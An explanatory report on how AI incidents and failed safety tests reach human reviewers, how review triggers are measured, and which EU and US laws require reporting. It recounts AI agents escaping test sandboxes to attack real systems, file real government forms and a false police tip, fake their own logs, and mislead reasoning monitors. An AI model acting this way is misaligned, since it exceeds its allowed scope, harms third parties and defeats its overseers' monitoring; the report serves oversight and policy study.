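# Thresholds for human review of AI incidents and failed safety tests, and the effect of biased reporting

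## How an AI incident or a failed test reaches a human reviewer

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm. Developers, the companies that use their systems and regulators learn of possible incidents through system logs, automated monitors, user complaints, press reports and the results of safety tests. Nearly all of this material is harmless, and there is too much of it for people to read. Each organisation therefore sets triggers, which are conditions that send a case to a person or oblige someone to report it. The threshold is the value or level of severity at which a trigger fires. Serious cases go unread if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, reviewers spend their time on harmless cases and may still miss the serious ones.

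In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched for every case in which a model under test had broken into somebody's real computer systems. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, each a log of what a model wrote and did in one run. The first automated pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. The search found four incidents of that severity, all of which the company already knew about.

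### One case, from event to report

In this invented example, a developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. The agent's task is to fill in a practice copy of the form a city's residents use to report gas leaks.

1. Event: the practice page fails to load. The agent looks for the form elsewhere, finds the city's real one and submits a leak report for an address it made up.
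2. Detection: monitoring software registers that data has left the test network.
3. Record: the logging system stores the agent's instructions, the pages it opened, the text it typed and the city's automatic reply.
4. Score or rule: one of the developer's rules covers any form sent to a government website. Separately, a model rates the transcript for likely harm and gives it 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.
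5. Trigger: the score falls short of the developer's threshold of 0.6, but the rule fires regardless and the case enters the review queue.
6. Human review: an engineer reads the log the next morning, confirms that the form was real and finds two earlier runs that ended the same way.
7. Action: she stops the test, closes the network route and escalates the case, which means that she passes it to someone with more authority, here the head of safety. He calls the city. A dispatcher had thrown the report out because it gave no phone number.
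8. External report: the company's lawyers work out whether any law obliges it to notify a regulator, and its managers decide whether to publish.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

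Part of the response to an incident can come before human review. After the break-ins, Anthropic installed a classifier (a model that sorts activity into categories) that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human.

Cases also get lost on the way to a reviewer, most often early on. On 18 July 2026 another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company found the case on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed anything themselves. In July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and Fortune (2026) reported that none of the victims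 had detected the intrusion before being notified. People do detect some incidents, though. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

A safety filter's detections are of little use to a reviewer unless they are recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that stopped a safety filter from both blocking and logging. It applied to about 133 million exchanges with some 50,000 people on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and finding the dangerous exchanges later would have required going back to the raw transcripts. Even a complete list of alerts may not be enough for a reviewer to work out what went wrong. Ezell,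 Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators also need the agent's activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack the most informative of this material, such as the agent's written reasoning, because developers regard it as sensitive.

### Incident, near miss, hazard, failed test

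Four terms recur from here on, and people who work with them disagree about the edges of each.

The definition of an AI incident at the top of this section follows *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD limits the term to actual harm, which it lists as injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The visa applications are hard to place on that list. The White House spoke of "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found "had minimal real-world impact". Both descriptions can be accurate,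 and whether an unprocessed false application harms anyone depends on whether wasted capacity and a false entry in a government system count as harm. The question matters much less under the broader definition of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that also accepts "near harm" events. Statutes draw the line in other places, as the next section explains.

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so. It can be hard to tell how easily harm could have occurred. The Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam, and it never reached a homicide detective. The model had left the name and contact fields empty. If the site rejects every such form, the tip was never likely to become a false lead, but if the filter caught it by luck, detectives came close to pursuing it. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so an outsider cannot tell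 whether this was a near miss.

"Hazard" has two meanings in the literature. The OECD defines it as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it more narrowly for a flaw in the system itself. They call it a situation when the flaw meets the outside world, and near misses and harm events come after that. If someone connects a test environment to the internet by mistake and the agent never uses the connection during a run, that run is a hazard under the OECD's definition but a situation under Wei and Heim's. A company that counts hazards will therefore get very different totals depending on which definition it uses. The text below uses the OECD's.

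A safety-test failure is a test result that shows dangerous capability, harmful behaviour or an ineffective safeguard beyond a level set in advance. One of the break-ins is hard to classify under this definition. During an exercise to retrieve a secret from a practice machine, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 real systems installed it. This was clearly not a pass, but Anthropic had set no level for such behaviour. It also says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Under a strict reading of the definition, therefore, no test failed. Other people can check a strict reading, but it leaves out behaviour that nobody anticipated.

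A failed test can also be an incident, since a test that reaches real systems can damage them. The AI Incident Database, on its page *Claude*, lists another of these break-ins as an incident, although it happened during an evaluation.

### Three decisions with three thresholds

People discussing "the threshold" for AI incidents tend to treat three decisions as one: whether an employee looks at a case, whether company leadership must decide on it, and whether a regulator must be told.

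An employee can review a case in minutes or hours, so the company can set the threshold for this review as low as its staff can handle. In the gas-leak case, a form sent to a government website was enough. Leadership gets involved when a case requires a power the reviewer lacks, such as delaying a release or contacting an outside party on the company's behalf. The head of safety had to decide about the gas-leak report because it had reached a city's emergency system, regardless of how low the risk score was. Whether the company must tell a regulator depends on the wording of the law, which usually covers particular kinds of serious harm and may well not cover an abandoned leak report.

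A case can meet one of these thresholds without meeting the others. If a laboratory test reveals a dangerous capability, leadership may have to decide on a release even though nothing has happened that a regulator counts as an incident. A company may have to report a death even though its monitors gave the related conversation a low score and no employee had opened it.

The Philadelphia case shows what goes wrong when the decisions are not kept separate. The police called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Anthropic found the case 72 days after the tip, and the police received notice nine days later. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident could have shortened only those last nine days. Shortening the first 72 would have required a better trigger for employee review.

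Two days after Anthropic contacted the police, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, declared that companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It concerned the duty to report incidents, which is separate from how hard a company must look for them. A company that looks less will have less to report.

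### Rules and scores

A rule trigger fires when a stated condition is met, such as a form being sent to a government site, a person dying, or a model reaching a certain result on a test. Anyone can read the rule in advance and check afterwards whether staff followed it. It needs no past data, so it can be used for events that have never happened. Someone still has to judge whether an injury was "serious", however, and the rule covers only what its authors thought of. The instructions for the Philadelphia run had the same weakness, although they were not a review trigger. They barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive but, according to ABC News, "did not rule out form submissions".

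A score trigger fires when a risk score passes a cutoff. The score ranks cases by likelihood of harm, severity or both, and can come from a person, a formula or a model. Scores can pick up combinations that no rule lists, and an organisation can match the number of alerts to the number of reviewers by moving the cutoff (a later section covers how to choose it). But somebody has to establish what a score of 0.6 means, and that takes past cases with known outcomes. A score can also go wrong in ways that a simple rule cannot. For example, Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, the one that most concerned the company, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and their verdicts followed its account. A rule against uploading anything to a public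 software repository would have fired whatever the model wrote.

Many systems use both, as the invented developer does, so that a low score cannot cancel a rule.

### Measuring a trigger

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 cases in a month, and assume for now that somebody knows the truth about each one. The numbers in this example are made up.

| | Real incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
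| Trigger fires | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Trigger does not fire | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real incidents: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.
- Recall is the share of real incidents that the trigger catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the trigger wrongly selects: 199 of 9,950, or 2%.
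- Precision is the share of triggered cases that are real incidents: 40 of 239, or about 17%.

A false-positive rate of 2% sounds good, and yet five out of six cases on the reviewer's desk are harmless, because harmless cases are so much more common to begin with. Writing *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the base rate falls to 0.05%, with five real incidents in 10,000 cases, the same trigger catches four of them along with about 200 harmless cases. Precision drops to 2%, even though the trigger itself is no worse. Anthropic's big scan is an extreme example. Its first pass flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, and if only the four break-ins count as real incidents, fewer than one flag in a million led to a real incident.

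Outside an invented example, nobody can fill in the whole table. Reviewers read the 239 cases in the top row and learn which are real. They do not read the other 9,761, so the ten missed incidents come to light only if someone complains, a journalist calls or a later search finds them. Say that two do. The developer's records then show 42 incidents, of which the trigger caught 40, and its recall appears to be 95% when it is really 80%. This is the central difficulty with review thresholds. People set them and check them with recorded cases, and the record is incomplete, partly because of the very triggers under examination. (Why reports go missing in the first place has a section of its own.)

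Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one, and nobody could have known this from the search's own results. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and the earliest incident it had reported by then, from April, had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. That first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of transcripts that the review had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

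The larger scan that followed makes a fifth case of that severity less likely, but it too could find only what its two automated passes were able to recognise. Anthropic then checked whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the break-ins in the three main incidents. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three. These incidents are not a random sample, because they include only ones that somebody found. Even if they were, the exact 95% confidence interval for the classifiers' recall, the share of all such incidents they would stop, would run from about 9% to 99%.

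## Legal rules that decide which AI incidents must be reported

Whether a company must tell a regulator about an incident depends on where it operates. The European Union and California have reporting rules in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has published voluntary practices and demanded disclosure, but Congress has not passed a reporting law. Most of the binding rules apply only once someone has been hurt or something damaged, so a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it to anyone.

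### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which other companies build into products of their own. Both duties rest on the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

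- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss does not meet this definition. The item on fundamental rights is the broadest, because it requires neither an injury nor a financial loss. If a hiring system ranks women lower because of their sex, it may breach anti-discrimination law even if no applicant finds out.

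The word "indirectly" also matters because AI systems often do harm through a person who relies on them. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published for consultation in September 2025, includes an example in which a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The resulting injury counts as indirectly caused by the system, even though the doctor chose the treatment.

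Article 73 places the duty to report on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer, must inform the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident. The provider then reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

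The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a withdrawal or recall. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Without this rule, a software update that fixes the fault could also destroy the evidence.

These reporting rules do not bind anyone yet. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it depends on the Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

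Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

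Article 55 does not turn "without undue delay" into a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does. A signatory sends its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy) or a model copying its own weights out;
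- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The five-day category goes beyond the list in Article 3(49). If a thief has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the theft may have caused none of the four outcomes listed there, but a signatory would still have to report it.

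A company that has not signed is still bound by Article 55 and must show in some other way that it complies. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those spent on later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's presumption threshold. Frontier developers must report incidents whatever their revenue, although some of the law's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.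 The law does not require reports from businesses that only use somebody else's model.

The event that fires the trigger is a "critical safety incident". Earlier drafts of the bill worded this differently, and some papers still cite them. The enacted definition has four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
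2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

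The second and fourth kinds depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human committed it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

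So three of the four kinds require harm, and two of those require death or injury. If criminals steal a model's weights and hurt no one, the theft is not a critical safety incident under the first kind. The threshold for the second kind is less clear. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only once more than 50 people have been killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property has been lost. But a lawyer could argue that "harm" also covers a smaller injury from an event that might have grown much larger.

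Only the fourth kind can cover a case in which nobody has yet been harmed. Suppose a developer uses its own model for programming, and the model edits a log so that the monitoring software won't see it using a forbidden password. The model has deceived its developer and subverted monitoring when nobody was testing for this. The developer must still decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 victims or $1 billion, and honest engineers could disagree about that. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", so it would not apply if the model hid its actions during an ordinary test of programming skill.

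Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a developer to notify the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident." If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

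The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it covers less than the phrase "imminent risk" suggests. For example, a theft of model weights that could soon help someone kill does not trigger the rule unless the theft has already injured someone or the case fits another of the four kinds of incident. The rule is useful mainly when harm has begun and may spread, or when a deceptive model is about to cause harm.

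The developer's report includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later. Since the developer has to explain why the incident qualifies, the state mostly receives reports of incidents that a developer has already judged to meet the threshold. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's.

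Under this section, the office can review reports and pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The section does not give it the power to order a model off the market. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each breach of the law. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

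### New York

New York's RAISE Act changed a great deal between the legislature's vote in June 2025 and its final form. The version the legislature passed would have required developers to report many incidents that caused no harm. It covered a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use, but only when the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". For example, a developer would have had to report stolen weights as soon as the theft showed that this risk had grown.

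Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's law, and amendments followed in 2026. The final act applies to large developers of frontier models and largely adopts California's categories. The main difference is a shorter deadline, which according to the governor's announcement is 72 hours after a company determines that an incident occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

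### The federal voluntary practices

US federal law has no general requirement to report AI incidents. An explainer published by the broadcaster CNA on 16 September 2026 described existing rules that might apply to them. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal statutes add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known dangers, but only if the concealment is an unfair or deceptive practice. Each of these rules covers a particular kind of harm, to investors, consumers or the owners of data. A developer that finds dangerous behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if none of these groups has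 been affected.

The most detailed federal document about such behaviour is voluntary. Three federal bodies published it on 16 October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The document lists ten key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to do so. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and that the two terms mean the same thing for now.

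According to the law firm's account in the National Law Review, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight, and they may be "explicit or implicit". A control "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

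Neither definition includes harm. The invented agent from the previous section sent a gas-leak report to a real city because its practice form had failed to load. Nobody had forbidden it to use the real form, but the exercise plainly implied that it should stay on the practice one, so it broke an implicit limit. If the action was "significant", this was a full control incident, even though a dispatcher threw the report away. It would have been a control near-miss if the agent had filled in the real form but a network filter had stopped it from submitting it. The gas-leak report could therefore be a control incident in NIST's sense but only a near miss in the usual sense, which depends on whether harm occurred.

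The definition also differs from that of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source, whether or not it attacks another system. The document's examples include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties and making unauthorised payments.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, and models into which somebody has deliberately built a hidden trigger. Suppose an agent visits a web page and then sends $5,000 to a stranger. The payment can be a control incident if the agent came up with the idea itself, but the agencies treat the same payment as instructed if the agent was following instructions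 hidden on the page.

Excluding attacks from the definition makes sense because an agent that departs from its task without any attacker is evidence about the model and its controls, and a count that mixed such cases with attacks would be hard to interpret. But a reviewer often has to find out why the agent acted before deciding whether the event falls within the definition, and this may take longer than seeing that money has gone missing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot for organisations that agents attack. He also objects that the document is written for AI developers and does not cover the victims. The document is written for developers, but its practices do ask them to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those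 used only to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties.

Companies should first meet their legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They are then invited to share information about control incidents and near-misses with two federal centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. Their reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and what explains them, not only on which systems were compromised. Finally, companies should share details with the public where appropriate and "as early as feasible", The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

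Voluntary practices can still acquire legal weight. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and insurers to use them as a benchmark for what a reasonable developer would do. California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules, provided that the federal standards are equivalent or stricter and are intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the federal document instead breaks California law if it fails to do so. The October practices probably would not qualify, because they only invite companies to share information, while California gives them 15 days to report. A later version might qualify. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update its main guidance on incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, but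 has set no deadlines.

### The White House demand and the pending bills

The White House's Super Intelligence Force took a harder line than the agencies. Its statement of 9 October 2026 called the immediate disclosure of incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The statement named no penalty and, at least in press accounts, did not define an incident. A White House task force also cannot create a binding duty for private companies just by announcing one, because such a duty requires a statute, or a regulation or order based on one.

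The Force's next steps fit this reading. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter there. According to Hoefer, it also put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to the government. So that process did not yet exist when the Force demanded immediate disclosure. On 17 October the Force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting requirements (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). His remarks imply that there were no such requirements at the time.

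The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which puts the deadline in the first half of February 2027 whether the count starts from its creation on 4 October or from its first meeting. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), part of its job is to review current reporting mechanisms and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", so it may not ask Congress for a new law. It has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a summary on a software company's news page.

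Companies still have reasons to comply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and the government has ways to act on it. In February 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). A developer that received the demand of 9 October could reasonably worry about its contracts and its next release. But it had no stated criteria for which events to disclose, which makes the demand hard to follow consistently.

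The milestones listed for the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business have joined do not require companies to report incidents either. The White House announced the dates on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps may help companies find incidents.

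Several bills before Congress would set different triggers for reporting. A House bill of 25 June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under such a rule, a test result could require a report even if no incident had occurred. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

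Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would make outside evaluators responsible for reporting. If they found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. A company would not be the only judge of whether its model had crossed the threshold, but the evaluators would see only what their periodic assessments covered.

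A federal law could also remove existing duties. Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) would be "federalized" under the FRONTIER Act, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws too. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

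### Harm requirements and starting points compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. The first four rows are law, although only two of them apply yet.

| Rule | Who reports | Event | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient and its powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority; can order withdrawal or recall | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
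| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | As above, except for the Code's cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | AI Office; can evaluate, restrict or withdraw a model | In force; the Code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or limb | Office of Emergency Services; reviews reports and can pass them on | In force |
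| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; oversees developers | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Control incident or near-miss | No | None fixed for voluntary reports | Centres at NIST and the NSA; receive information | Voluntary |
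| Super Intelligence Force demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Not specified | "Immediately" | Federal officials; process still being designed | No penalty announced |

In general, companies are legally required to report incidents only after harm has occurred, and reporting earlier warning signs is voluntary. Regulators therefore learn least about the cases that could still warn them. Lawmakers have some reason to tie the legal duty to harm. A death or a wrecked power station is fairly easy to recognise, so a company can tell when it has to report and a court can tell when it has failed to. "Significant uninstructed actions" are common in testing and take judgement to identify. If a government attached fines to not reporting them, it might receive either thousands of trivial reports or many legal opinions arguing that no report was due.

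The deadlines in the table are hard to compare because they start from different moments. Suppose that an AI agent escapes its developer's control, interferes with a hospital's equipment and seriously injures a patient on 1 March. The developer's engineers trace the injury to the agent on 12 March. Its lawyers conclude on 10 April that this was a "loss of control" in the legal sense.

Under the EU's Code, the company has 15 days from learning of its model's involvement, so its first report is due on 27 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". If the engineers' finding counts as the discovery, the report is also due on 27 March. If discovery requires knowing that the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, the report is due on 25 April. New York's 72 hours end on 13 April if they run from the company's determination, as the governor described.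 New York's deadline sounds much the strictest, but it would then fall 17 days after the EU's, and the company could delay it further by taking longer over the legal analysis.

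## How the legal rules perform on real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, to measure their full ability. The test network could reach the internet only through one internal service that fetched software packages. The models, running as AI agents, found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one that was online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials.

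Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed that the agents ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left notes for each other, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

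The table applies the rules from the previous section to these facts.

| Rule | Event it covers | Facts of the breach | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Access to a frontier model's weights, with death or injury | Agents entered another company's servers; no reported injuries | No |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, but no reported loss near $1 billion | No, on the natural reading |
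| | Loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control; no reported injuries | No |
| | Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Death or serious harm to health | None reported | No |
| | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion | No |
| | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Depends on whether agents took personal data | Unclear |
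| | Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents compromised a company's servers | Arguable |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Agents broke into live systems with stolen credentials | Probably |
| Federal practices | Control incident | Agents left the test network and attacked a third party | Yes |

### California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

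Press accounts gave the testing context as one reason the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The statute's exception is narrower. It covers only tests designed to elicit the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer. If a model escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control. The first three kinds wouldn't cover the Hugging Face breach even outside a test, because it caused too little harm.

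The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but the agents also faked parts of their own logs, which looks like deception aimed at the company's monitoring. The test was meant to measure attacks on practice targets, and these logs belonged to OpenAI's real systems, though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that hiding evidence is part of hacking and so the test did invite it. It would be harder to prove that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law's wording on unsupervised cyberattacks, which Counsel Stack reproduces, fits 700 agents attacking a company on their own initiative. But people could reasonably disagree about whether an attack to get test answers shows a foreseeable risk of a disaster as large as the law requires.

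Snow gave his assessment about two weeks before METR published its finding about the faked logs. He was probably right given what the public knew by 10 August, but the later finding was a reason to look at the fourth kind again.

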